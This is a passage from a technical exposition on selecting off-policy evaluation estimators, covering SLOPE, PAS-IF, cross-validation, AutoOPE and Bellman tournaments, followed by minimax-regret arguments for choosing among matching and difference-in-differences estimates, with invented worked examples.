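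The log contains rewards for the actions taken, so an evaluator can at least cross-validate the reward model inside the direct method (DM). But analysts usually refit the winning model to all the data, and *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) shows that the ranking can change when they do. For example, a flexible model might lose to a simple one when both learn from 800 records and beat it when both learn from 1,000. This can happen even in large samples if the number of context variables grows with the number of records. Jain and colleagues derive a correction that estimates the refitted model's error from its own training records, but their proof requires normally distributed contexts and known logging probabilities that do not depend on the context. The reward model that predicts best also may not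 give the most accurate estimate of the policy's value.

### Ordering the estimators by bias

The statistician Oleg Lepski worked on a similar problem in the early 1990s. To estimate the height of a curve at one point, an analyst averages nearby observations. A wider neighbourhood contains more observations, which reduces noise, but it also includes parts of the curve with different heights, which introduces bias. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) explains how Lepski detected this bias by comparing estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes. Estimates from small neighbourhoods have almost no bias, so they differ from one another only by chance. As the neighbourhood widens, the estimate eventually differs from the earlier ones by more than chance can explain, and the analyst stops widening it just before that point.

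Su and colleagues adapted the idea to OPE in a method called SLOPE. The evaluator lists $M$ estimators from the least biased to the most biased. Each has a confidence width $\text{CNF}(i)$, chosen so that with high probability estimate $i$ lies within that distance of its own average. SLOPE draws an interval of two widths on either side of each estimate and selects the last estimator before the intervals stop having a point in common:

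$$I(i)=[\hat\theta_i-2\,\text{CNF}(i),\ \hat\theta_i+2\,\text{CNF}(i)],\qquad \hat i=\max\{i:\ I(1)\cap\dots\cap I(i)\neq\emptyset\}$$

Here is an invented example with four estimators.

| Estimator | Estimate | Width | Interval | Common to all so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.44 to 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
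| 4 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.76 to 0.84 | nothing |

SLOPE selects the third estimator and reports 0.62. The first three estimators could all be unbiased, because every value between 0.54 and 0.68 lies in all three of their intervals, and the third is the most precise of them. The fourth is more precise still, but no value lies in all four intervals, and the ordering implies that the fourth estimator is the biased one.

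The theorem behind SLOPE compares it with an oracle, an imaginary analyst who knows how biased each estimator is. Let $B(i)$ be an upper bound on the bias of estimator $i$, which the evaluator does not need to know. Suppose these bounds never fall along the list, and the widths never rise and never shrink by more than a factor $\kappa$ from one estimator to the next. Then, with high probability,

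$$|\hat\theta_{\hat i}-\theta|\ \le\ 6\,(1+1/\kappa)\ \min_i\{B(i)+\text{CNF}(i)\}$$

Statisticians call this kind of result an oracle inequality. It limits the error to a fixed multiple of the best error bound the oracle could have obtained from the same list.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the truth in the example is 0.60 and the four biases are 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. The third estimator is the last one whose bias is smaller than its width. Each of the first three estimates is within twice its width of the truth, so all three intervals contain 0.60 and SLOPE cannot stop before the third. If SLOPE goes further, the interval it selects must still overlap the third one, so the error is at most six times the third width, or 0.24. The rest of the proof compares the third estimator with the oracle's choice and introduces $\kappa$.

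In the example the actual error is 0.02, but the theorem's limit is much looser. The widths shrink by at most half, so $\kappa=0.5$ and the constant is 18. Multiplying this by the oracle's best sum of bias and width, 0.07, gives a limit of 1.26, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The theorem is more informative about how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. Su and colleagues show that, in one setting, SLOPE's error shrinks almost as fast as if the evaluator had known how smoothly rewards vary with the action.

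They tested this setting with simulated decisions on a continuous scale, such as a dose or a price. No logged action equals the one the target policy would choose, so the estimator uses records with similar actions, and a bandwidth determines how similar they must be. The design had 1,000 combinations of settings with 30 repetitions each, and the plotted results cover 480 of those combinations. Choosing among seven bandwidths, SLOPE did better overall than any single bandwidth. When the only choices were 1/4 and 1/32, it used the wider one in small samples and switched to the narrower one as the data grew.

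A second set of experiments used tasks with many steps. Importance weighting multiplies one ratio per step, so its variance can become very large. One family of estimators weights only the first few steps and uses a model for the rest, and SLOPE chose how many steps to weight. SLOPE was significantly more accurate than MAGIC, an earlier method that blends the same estimators, in 25 per cent of the 106 conditions and significantly less accurate in 16 per cent. In a 22-step problem where weighting two steps is best, SLOPE chose two in 90 per cent of runs with 500 logged episodes.

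The estimators in all of these experiments have a natural order, since a wider bandwidth or fewer weighted steps means more bias. Different kinds of estimator may have no such order. In the invented training data, matching, matched difference-in-differences (DID) and plain DID gave effects of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 dollars. In a large sample their intervals would be narrow and not overlap, so SLOPE would select whichever estimator the evaluator had listed first, giving 1,000 dollars if that was matching and 3,000 if it was plain DID.

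### Practising on a policy whose value is known

Companies often run several decision rules side by side, which gives them another way to compare estimators. The evaluator sets aside the data from one rule, called the pseudo-target. The rule's average reward in that data directly measures its value. The evaluator then applies each candidate estimator to the other rules' data and keeps the one whose estimate is closest to that value.

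This assumes that the best estimator for the pseudo-target is also the best for the policy of interest. Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, object that evaluators usually want to know about policies unlike any they have run. Their method, PAS-IF, builds a more suitable pseudo-target out of the log:

1. A neural network learns a rule for dividing the log. The rule gives each record a probability of entering a pseudo-target sample, depending on its context and action, and the other records form a pseudo-logging sample.
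2. Training adjusts the rule until the two samples differ in their actions about as much as the real target and logging policies do, with roughly a fifth of the records in the pseudo-target sample.
3. Each candidate uses the pseudo-logging sample to estimate the value of the policy that the pseudo-target sample represents. The squared distance from that sample's average reward, averaged over ten resampled versions of the log, is the candidate's estimated error.

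Suppose a log has 1,000 records, half for advertisement A and half for B, and the target policy would show A 80 per cent of the time. Moving 160 A records and 40 B records into the pseudo-target sample matches the target policy's mix. The remaining 800 records are then 42.5 per cent A, so the ratio for A is 1.88 instead of the true 1.6, and PAS-IF would produce a slightly less extreme split.

Udagawa and colleagues compared PAS-IF with the simple pseudo-target method on simulated logs of 2,000 records. Both methods chose from 21 candidate estimators, whose tuning constants the researchers had set with SLOPE. PAS-IF chose more accurate estimators, especially when the target policy was far from both logging policies. The researchers also used the chosen estimators to try to pick the best of 20 policies. The value of the policy picked with PAS-IF was on average 0.8 per cent below that of the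 best policy, compared with 3.4 per cent for the simple method.

A test on real data used 40,985 records from a shopping site that had run three rules for handing out coupons in April 2021. Each rule was treated as the target in turn, with the average revenue recorded under it taken as the true value. The table shows how much larger the chosen estimator's mean squared error was than the best candidate's.

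| Target rule | Simple pseudo-target | PAS-IF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176% | 161% |
| 2 | 183% | 69% |
| 3 | 358% | 189% |

PAS-IF did better each time, though for the first rule the difference was small compared with the variation across the ten runs. Even with PAS-IF, the chosen estimator often had more than twice the error of the best one. The average correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the candidates was only 0.00 to 0.34.

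### Checking each candidate against an unbiased estimator

Cief and colleagues dispute the common view that cross-validation cannot work for OPE. They argue that held-out labels in ordinary prediction are noisy too, and that analysts handle the noise by averaging. In OPE, an unbiased estimator such as inverse propensity scoring (IPS) can give a noisy estimate of the policy's value from the held-out part of the log. They call this estimator the validator. It is a reference estimator, meaning that the selection rule treats it as unbiased when comparing the others with it.

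The procedure splits the log at random ten times. Each time, the candidate computes an estimate $\hat V$ from one part and the validator computes an estimate $\tilde V$ from the other, with more data going to whichever is noisier. The candidate's score is the average squared distance between the two estimates. To guard against selecting a candidate that scored well by chance, the procedure adds a margin to each score for the variation between splits, then selects the candidate with the lowest total.

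If the two parts are independent and every candidate faces the same split, the expected score is

$$E\big[(\hat V-\tilde V)^2\big]=(\text{bias of }\hat V-\text{bias of }\tilde V)^2+\text{Var}(\hat V)+\text{Var}(\tilde V)$$

When the validator is unbiased, a candidate's score equals its mean squared error plus the validator's variance. That variance is the same for every candidate, so on average the scores rank the candidates correctly. If the validator is biased, candidates that share its bias get better scores than they should. In this invented example, the validator has a standard deviation of 0.10.

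| Candidate | True MSE | Score, unbiased validator | Score, validator 0.10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 |
| 0.10 too high, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.0104 | 0.0204 | 0.0104 |

When Cief and colleagues used the direct method as the validator, their procedure selected the direct method even though it performed poorly. They suspect that the same kind of bias explains why PAS-IF often chose the direct method in their tests.

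Su and colleagues had argued that cross-validation fails because no comparison is both unbiased and low in variance. Cief and colleagues accept the high variance and reduce part of it by splitting repeatedly. But all the splits come from one log, so as they are added, the score approaches the distance between the candidate's estimate and the validator's estimate on that whole log. Any error in the validator's estimate remains. The error bound that Cief and colleagues derive has a separate term for this error, which shrinks only with more records.

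The experiments used nine classification datasets turned into decision problems, with 500 runs each. When choosing between IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust (DR) estimator, cross-validation with a DR validator was significantly better than every other selection method on two datasets and never much worse on the rest. It also did well with a target policy that avoids good actions, for which DR is no longer the best estimator, so it was not simply choosing its own validator. SLOPE did worse there. IPS and DR are both unbiased, so their intervals usually overlap, and SLOPE mostly moved on to DR, however noisy DR was. A broader test with 90 conditions required choosing both a type of estimator and its tuning constant. Cross-validation had about a tenth of the mean squared error of PAS-IF, and SLOPE could not be used because the right order of the candidates was unknown. IPS was unbiased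 in all these tests because the researchers had built the logging policies themselves, whereas a hospital that has to guess how its doctors chose treatments has no validator known to be unbiased.

Medical researchers and marketers have a related selection problem when they want to know who benefits from a treatment. Their estimand is the average effect among people with characteristics $x$, written $\tau(x)$. With estimates $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ of the average outcome with and without treatment, and $\hat e$ of the probability of treatment, they can calculate a stand-in for each held-out person's effect:

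$$\varphi=\hat\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_0(x)+\frac{W-\hat e(x)}{\hat e(x)\,(1-\hat e(x))}\,\big(Y-\hat\mu_W(x)\big)$$

If unconfoundedness and overlap hold, and either the outcome estimates or the treatment probabilities are right, $\varphi$ is a noisy but unbiased measurement of $\tau(x)$. Cross-validation then works almost as usual, with one noisy measurement per person instead of one for the whole dataset. Schuler, Baiocchi and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, recommend fitting many kinds of model and choosing between them with an objective learned from the validation data. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, found that no criterion was best in every setting. Criteria tended to favour candidates built the same way as the criterion's reference estimates, much as a biased validator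 does in OPE.

### Learning from simulated tasks

In a simulation the researcher sets the true value, so every estimator's error is known. In *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024), Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema generated 250,000 simulated OPE tasks and measured how well a range of estimators did on each. They described each task-estimator pair by 43 features, such as the number of records, the variance of the rewards and the distance between the two policies. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the mean squared error from these features. Given a new log, their method, AutoOPE, selects the estimator with the lowest predicted error and needs no further training.

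One test of AutoOPE used data from a fashion retailer that had shown some customers random items and others items chosen by a learning algorithm. The random data served as the log and the algorithm as the target policy. The estimator AutoOPE chose had a mean squared error 79 per cent above that of the best candidate, compared with 454 per cent for PAS-IF. AutoOPE's predicted ranking of the estimators had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, compared with 0.08 for PAS-IF. On 40 tasks made from eight classification datasets, AutoOPE chose a more accurate estimator than PAS-IF did in 37, and it was about ten times faster.

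These results are strong for a model trained only on simulated data, but the theory behind them requires two conditions that nobody can confirm from a log. The 43 features must determine how large each estimator's error is, and real tasks must resemble the simulated ones, because the error bound grows with the distance between the two. Felicioni and colleagues say that this distance is unknown and rely on their experiments to suggest that it is small. The experiments don't show how well the method works on logs with hidden confounding, because in every experiment either the researchers or a random draw determined the logged actions.

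In an empirical Monte Carlo study, economists simulate data that resemble their own, build in a known effect, and see which estimator recovers it best. One design keeps only people who did not take part in the programme and labels some of them as participants, using a model of who takes part in the real data, so the true effect is zero. Another design fits a statistical model to the whole dataset and draws new samples from it.

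Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested both designs on the job training data, where the randomised trial shows how far off each estimator is. Both were worse than a random pick at finding the estimators with the smallest bias. They did better at finding those with the smallest mean squared error, but a simple bootstrap, which resamples the original data, was at least as good and often better. The paper also shows in theory that neither design is likely to be informative except under restrictive conditions. One reason is that the design with fake participation selects its fake participants on recorded characteristics alone, so unconfoundedness holds in the simulation whether or not it holds in the real data.

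Advani and colleagues advise researchers, for now, to use a range of estimators and compare the results. The comparison can show how much the answer depends on the method, but not whether an assumption shared by all the estimators is true.

### Bellman tournaments

Newer work addresses decisions made in sequence, where an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation that follows. Many estimators for these problems use a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the target policy. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. Different algorithms and settings produce different candidate Q-functions, and the evaluator has to choose among them.

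The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that its current value equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what comes next. A candidate's Bellman residual is the gap between the two sides of this equation. A single logged step gives a noisy measurement of this gap, called the temporal-difference (TD) error. Choosing the candidate with the smallest average squared TD error can favor the wrong one, because the average also includes variance from the randomness of the next situation, and the amount of variance differs between candidates.

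Suppose each episode has two steps and no discounting. The starting state gives no reward and is equally likely to lead to a good state, which gives a reward of 2, or a bad state, which gives 0.

| | Share of records | Correct candidate | Flattened candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value in the good situation | 1/4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Value in the bad situation | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
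| **Average squared TD error** | | **0.50** | **0.25** |

The correct candidate predicts the average, 1, at every start, but the next value is always 2 or 0, so the prediction is off by 1. The flattened candidate halves these errors but is wrong later, and it is still selected.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid squaring. They multiply each TD error by a critic, which is a function of the situation and action, and then average, so that the randomness cancels out. The ideal critic would be the candidate's own error, which nobody knows. But if another candidate is close to the truth, the difference between the two candidates is close to that error. Every candidate therefore plays against every other. With $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$, and primes for the next situation with actions chosen by the target policy, the score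 of candidate $i$ against opponent $j$ is

$$\Big|\,\text{avg}\; h_{ij}\,(Q_i-r-\gamma Q_i')\,\Big|-\tfrac14\Big|\,\text{avg}\; h_{ij}\,(h_{ij}-\gamma h_{ij}')\,\Big|$$

A poor opponent is far from everything, and the second term keeps that distance from inflating a good candidate's score. The method selects the candidate whose worst score is lowest. In the example, the flattened candidate scores 0.125 − 0.031 = 0.094 against the correct one. The correct candidate's worst score is zero, so the method selects it.

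The method builds on the LSTD-Tournament of *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), which in effect uses the candidates themselves as critics. The guarantee for that method weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, as often happens when they differ only in a tuning constant. The newer guarantee avoids this problem. With $K$ candidates and an effective number $n$ of held-out steps, the error of the selected Q-function is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

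$$\Big(1+\frac{2L}{\kappa}\Big)\min_i\|Q_i-Q^\pi\|+\frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the true Q-function, $L$ limits how large the best candidate's Bellman residual can be relative to its error, and $C$ is a constant. The important number is $\kappa$. It must be positive, a condition called coercivity, which can fail when the target policy leads to situations that are rare in the log. When the log comes from the target policy itself, $\kappa$ is $1-\gamma$ and $L$ is $1+\gamma$. Even then, a discount factor of 0.9 allows the selected candidate 39 times the error of the best one. A weighted version of the tournament does not need coercivity, but it does need an estimate of how much more often the target policy would reach each situation than the logging policy did. The evaluator selects that estimate in a separate tournament.

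The experiments used simulated robots. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and DeepOPE is a benchmark with four robot environments and 220 test cases. The table gives the average error in the estimated policy value with 3,200 held-out steps. Hopper errors are in units of total reward, and DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range of policy values in each environment.

| Selection rule | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, model-based | DeepOPE |
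|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted tournament | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Weighted tournament | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, better version in each column | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.36 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

The tournaments clearly beat the squared TD error, and on Hopper the unweighted tournament also beats its predecessor. On DeepOPE the choice of tournament hardly matters, and they all have an average error of about 60 per cent of the range of policy values. The weighted tournament was more accurate overall in separate tests where some of the logged episodes came from the target policy.

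A small Bellman residual is also only an indirect sign of an accurate value. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) warn in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* that the two can be poorly aligned. Their estimator uses a tuning constant to mix one-step and two-step residuals, and they describe choosing this constant from logged data alone as a challenging problem that many OPE methods share.

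### When every candidate is biased

Each of these methods substitutes something for the unknown truth. SLOPE relies on an ordering, cross-validation on an unbiased validator, PAS-IF on a sample of the log, AutoOPE on a simulator, and the tournaments on the Bellman equation as estimated from the log. If the substitute is sound, the method can find a candidate nearly as good as the best one available, though even the best one may be poor.

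In the example of the doctors who gave a stronger drug to frail patients without recording frailty, suppose half the patients are frail, and the drug cures 40 per cent of frail patients and 80 per cent of the others. The doctors gave it to 80 per cent of the frail patients and 20 per cent of the rest. Giving it to everyone would cure 60 per cent, but the recorded cure rate among those who received it is 48 per cent, since four in five of them were frail. Because the records don't distinguish the two groups, IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator all converge on 48 per cent.

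SLOPE selects the last estimator on the list because all the intervals overlap around 48 per cent. Its oracle inequality still holds, because the oracle would also be 12 points off. Cross-validation compares each candidate with a validator that also gives 48 per cent, so it selects the candidate with the least noise. PAS-IF draws its pseudo-target sample from the same patients. AutoOPE would predict the same errors for an identical log in which frailty made no difference. In a tournament, a value of 48 per cent exactly satisfies the Bellman equation of the recorded data.

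Adding the correct estimate to the candidates may not help. Suppose a trial at a similar hospital put the cure rate at 60 per cent, and the evaluator adds that figure to the candidates. With a large log, cross-validation rejects it because it is 12 percentage points from the validator, and the tournament rejects it because it violates the Bellman equation. SLOPE selects it only if the evaluator ranks it first, which requires already trusting the trial more than the log.

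The simple pseudo-target method can do better because it can use a measurement from outside the confounded data. Suppose another ward with similar patients had followed a fixed rule, such as giving the strong drug to everyone over 60. That ward's cure rate is what the rule achieved, even if its doctors left information out of the records. Estimates of that rate from the first ward's log would be too low, showing the evaluator that all the candidate estimators are unreliable for this kind of policy. The comparison would not reveal an error that affects both wards alike, such as recording patients as cured too early.

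## Minimax regret as a rule for choosing a default

An evaluator who cannot tell from the data which assumption is false may still have to put a single number in a budget forecast. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on unknown facts, offers several rules for such cases. One of them, minimax regret, has been used to argue for reporting matched difference-in-differences (DID).

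### Three rules for choosing without knowing the truth

The rules all start from a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a loss for each option in each state. The regret of an option is its loss minus the loss of the best option available in the same state:

$$R(a,s)=L(a,s)-\min_{a'}L(a',s)$$

Here is an invented example with two options and two states.

| Option | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 |
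|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who minimises the worst loss picks B, because its loss is never more than 5, while A's can be 6. Someone who minimises the worst regret picks A, because its loss is never more than 2 above that of the best option in the same state, while B's can be 3 above. A third approach, usually called Bayesian, is to assign a probability to each state and minimise the average loss. This means picking A if the probability of state 1 is above 40 per cent and B if it is below.

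Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, prefers regret when nobody can defend a set of probabilities, because the largest regret measures how much worse a decision can be for lack of knowledge. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, interprets the largest regret as the most a government could have to pay if it had to compensate people for every wrong decision about a policy. Minimax regret can also guide the choice of a treatment when the data give only a range of effects. A variant called adaptation regret compares an estimator with an oracle that knows how large the bias could be.

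Minimising the worst loss can mean ignoring evidence. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, repeats an example from Hodges and Lehmann in which a person watches $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of heads. The person then names a number $\hat p$ and pays a fine of $(1-\hat p)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $\hat p^2$ if it is tails. The average fine is

$$(\hat p-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

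Naming one half guarantees an average fine of 1/4. No other rule can guarantee less, because the average fine for a fair coin is at least 1/4 whatever the person names. A person who minimises the worst average fine therefore names one half even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret leaves out the second term of the average fine, which nobody can avoid, and the minimax-regret rule uses the tosses. After 100 tosses, the rule's regret is about 0.002, while the regret from naming one half can be 0.25.

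Savage still had doubts about the rule. The minimax-regret estimate of $p$ moves the observed share of heads slightly towards one half. With 100,000 tosses, this improves on the observed share only if $p$ is within 0.04 of one half, and then by at most 0.64 per cent. Otherwise the observed share is better, and for a coin that always lands heads it has no error. Savage concluded that minimax is "at best a rule of thumb", and in a later preface listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. Opocher reports a similar criticism in current work, that the worst case is often implausible.

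### Why matched DID lies in the middle

Park and Sasaki apply minimax regret to an evaluator's choice among matching, matched DID and plain DID for the headline figure. Their argument starts from three conditions. The first two describe negative selection into the programme, and the third describes stable earnings.

1. Among people with the same earlier earnings, trainees earned no more than the comparison group in the base year, just before the programme.
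2. The comparison group's earlier earnings were higher throughout the distribution. For any amount, at least as large a share of the comparison group as of the trainees earned more than that.
3. Without training, earnings grow no faster for people who earned more in the past. In symbols, $\Phi(y)=E[Y_1-Y_0\mid W=0,\,Y_{-s}=y]$ never rises with $y$.

The invented training figures satisfy all three. Among people with the same 1974 earnings, trainees earned 1,000 dollars less in 1975 than the comparison group. Three quarters of the comparison group and one quarter of the trainees were high earners in 1974. In the comparison group, low earners' pay then grew by 3,000 dollars and high earners' by 1,000.

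Under these conditions the matching figure is the lowest and the DID figure the highest. Among people who earned $y$ in the matching year, write $\mu_1(y)$ for the trainees' average earnings in the base year and $\mu_0(y)$ for the comparison group's. The proof subtracts one formula from the next:

$$\theta^{DIDM}-\theta^{M}=E[\,\mu_0(Y_{-s})-\mu_1(Y_{-s})\mid W=1\,]$$

$$\theta^{DID}-\theta^{DIDM}=E[\Phi(Y_{-s})\mid W=1]-E[\Phi(Y_{-s})\mid W=0]$$

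The first difference is the trainees' shortfall in the base year, which is zero or positive under condition 1. In the invented example, it is 1,000 dollars. The second is the trainees' earnings growth, as predicted from their past earnings, minus the comparison group's. It is also zero or positive, because low earners' pay grows faster and trainees are mostly low earners. In the example, predicted growth is 2,500 dollars for trainees and 1,500 dollars for the comparison group, which accounts for the other 1,000 dollars of the gap between the estimates.

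Everything on the right-hand side of both equations is observable, so evaluators can find the order of the three figures by calculating them from the data. The conditions explain why the same order should recur. But the order is not evidence about which figure is correct. In the invented example, it is the same whether matching, matched DID or plain DID is right.

If conditions 1 and 2 are both reversed, so that trainees have the higher earnings, the order reverses and matched DID stays in the middle. If only one condition is reversed, matched DID can give the highest or lowest figure of the three. For example, if trainees had lower earnings in 1974 but earned more than comparable people in 1975, matched DID would give the lowest.

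### The order in real data

Park and Sasaki looked for this order in four datasets. Two combine trainees from the National Supported Work programme with respondents from a national survey, either the Current Population Survey (CPS) or the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). A third comes from a later American training scheme under the Job Training Partnership Act. Randomised trials of both programmes show how far each method is from the truth. Matching tended to give the lowest estimates and DID the highest, with matched DID between them. The pattern was similar across several matching procedures.

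The fourth dataset covers about two million schoolchildren in a large American city, with small classes as the treatment and test scores as the outcome. The estimates were in the same order in every subgroup the researchers plotted, and the margins of error were small.

They also checked the three conditions by plotting the relevant averages for the schoolchildren and for both National Supported Work comparisons, and found no clear violation. They could not check the fourth case, the Job Training Partnership Act, because they could not reconstruct the original sample and relied on published estimates. The four datasets also have limited variety, since three concern job training and two of those have the same trainees. Negative selection is to be expected when people join a training scheme after a bad year, but not when firms send their best sellers on a course.

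### The proof for the middle estimate

The minimax-regret theorem treats each of the three figures both as something the evaluator might report and as a possible true effect. It allows any loss of the form

$$L(a,\theta)=c(\theta)+\ell(|a-\theta|)$$

where $a$ is the reported figure and $\theta$ the true effect. The function $\ell$ is zero when the report is exactly right and never falls as the error grows. Absolute and squared error both qualify. The term $c(\theta)$ is a cost that depends only on the truth, such as the harm done by a bad programme whatever the evaluator reports about it.

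The truth is always one of the three figures, so the best available report has $\ell=0$. The term $c(\theta)$ cancels, and regret is $\ell(|a-\theta|)$. If the evaluator reports the lowest or highest figure, the worst case is that the figure at the other end is true, and the error is the distance between them. If the evaluator reports the middle figure, the largest possible error is the distance to the farther end, which is never longer than the distance between the two ends.

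Suppose the estimates, in thousands of dollars, are 1.0 from matching, 1.4 from matched DID and 3.0 from DID. If the loss is absolute error, the regrets are as follows.

| Reported figure | Truth is 1.0 | Truth is 1.4 | Truth is 3.0 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Matched DID, 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | **1.6** |
| DID, 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |

The proof does not depend on how matched DID works. If plain DID gave the middle figure in a study, the same argument would make plain DID the minimax regret choice. The theorem also leaves out sampling error, because it concerns the values the three methods would give with unlimited data. In a small study, matched DID could be so noisy that another method has a smaller mean squared error.

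### Three simulated worlds

Park and Sasaki illustrate the theorem with simulated data based on the National Supported Work samples. Each simulated person's past earnings are in the upper half ($L=1$) or the lower half ($L=-1$), and each person also has a hidden trait $U$, which is 1 or −1. Earnings without training, in thousands of dollars, are

$$Y_0(0)=g(Y_{-s})+(m-q)U+\varepsilon_0,\qquad Y_1(0)=g(Y_{-s})+pL+mU+\varepsilon_1$$

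where $g$ is a straight line fitted to the survey and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. The probability of training rises with $aL+cLU$. The researchers chose the five coefficients $a$, $c$, $p$, $q$ and $m$ to resemble the real data, then created each world by setting one of them to zero:

- With $m=0$, the hidden trait has no effect on later earnings, and matching is right.
- With $q=0$, it has no effect on earnings growth, and matched DID is right.
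- With $a=0$, training is equally common in both halves of the earnings distribution, and plain DID is right.

The table gives the regrets, measured as extra mean squared error in thousands of dollars squared. The first four columns of figures are for the CPS version and the last is for the PSID version.

| Reported estimate | Matching world | Matched DID world | DID world | Worst, CPS | Worst, PSID |
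|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Matched DID | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.000 | **0.043** | **0.020** |
| DID | 2.103 | 1.996 | 0.000 | 2.103 | 2.363 |

Matched DID has the smallest worst-case regret in both versions, but the design of the comparison gives it an advantage. In the DID world, trainees and non-trainees have the same mix of high and low past earners, so matching on that mix gives the same answer as plain DID. Matched DID is therefore wrong in only one of the three worlds.

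The simulated trainees also differ from the real ones, who were much poorer than the survey men. With the CPS coefficients ($a=1.65$, $c=1$), about 80 per cent of trainees in the first two worlds come from the upper half of past earners, which is the opposite of negative selection.

Some of the regrets look too small for the published coefficients. In the matched DID world, the CPS coefficients make matching overstate the effect by about 5,000 dollars for trainees in the upper half and understate it by the same amount for those in the lower half. Since four in five trainees are in the upper half, the average error should be about 3,000 dollars, which gives a regret of about 9. The published regret is 0.073, which is closer to the result of weighting the two halves equally. The same calculation gives a worst-case regret of about 1 for matched DID and 2 for plain DID. Matched DID would still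 come first, but matching would be last instead of a close second.

To test whether an evaluator could tell which of the three worlds the data came from, Park and Sasaki trained a random forest to do so. It was right 36.7 per cent of the time in the CPS version and 35.6 per cent in the PSID version, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. But in the CPS version, average earnings after the programme are about 12,400 dollars in the matching world and 14,500 in the DID world, so with a large dataset, anyone who knew what average to expect in each world could tell the two apart. Worlds A and B in the invented training example show the problem more clearly, because their observable data are identical.

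### When none of the estimates is right

The theorem limits the evaluator to reporting one of the three estimates. If any number is allowed, the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates does better. With estimates of 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0, a report of 2.0 is off by at most 1.0, compared with 1.6 for matched DID. Park and Sasaki describe their recommendation as similar to such midpoint rules but distinct from them. One reason to prefer matched DID, though unrelated to minimising the worst regret, is that 1.4 is correct under one of the three assumptions and 2.0 is correct under none of them.

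The theorem also limits the truth to the same three values. Manski argues that a method should be judged in every state the decision maker considers possible, including those in which its model is wrong. Suppose the evaluator thinks the programme might have reduced earnings by 5,000 dollars, perhaps because trainees missed a year of ordinary work. With squared error as the loss, the regrets become:

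| Reported figure | Truth is 1.0 | Truth is 1.4 | Truth is 3.0 | Truth is −5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 | 4.00 | 0 | **4.00** |
| Matched DID, 1.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 2.56 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| DID, 3.0 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 0 | 28.00 | 28.00 |

Minimax regret now selects matching. If the extra possibility were a gain of $3,500 instead of a loss, it would select plain DID, even though $3,500 is only just above the highest estimate. With absolute error, the rule selects matched DID whichever possibility is added. Matched DID's regret when the truth is a loss of $5,000 is then only $400, because the best available estimate is nearly as far from the truth. Squared error gives the same gap between two estimates more weight when both are far from the truth. The choice of loss function, which the theorem leaves almost completely open, therefore matters as soon as the truth can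 lie outside the range of the estimates.

The last table also shows how regret differs from error. If the truth is −5, matching has zero regret because it is the best of the three, but its estimate is a gain of 1,000 dollars from a programme that cost its trainees 5,000. In Park and Sasaki's theorem, regret equals error because one of the estimates is always exactly right. Outside that setting, a small regret means only that the other options were not much better. In the extreme case of the doctors who did not record frailty, all three off-policy estimators had zero regret and an error of 12 percentage points.

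Park and Sasaki's own linear illustration shows that this can happen even when their conditions hold. In that model a share $\rho$ of each year's earnings carries over to the next, and trainees' earnings are lower each year by $-\gamma$ for reasons unrelated to the training. With $\beta$ for the true effect and $D$ for the comparison group's lead in the matching year, the three methods give

$$\theta^{M}=\beta+(1+\rho)\gamma,\qquad \theta^{DIDM}=\beta+\rho\gamma,\qquad \theta^{DID}=\beta+\rho\gamma+\rho(1-\rho)D$$

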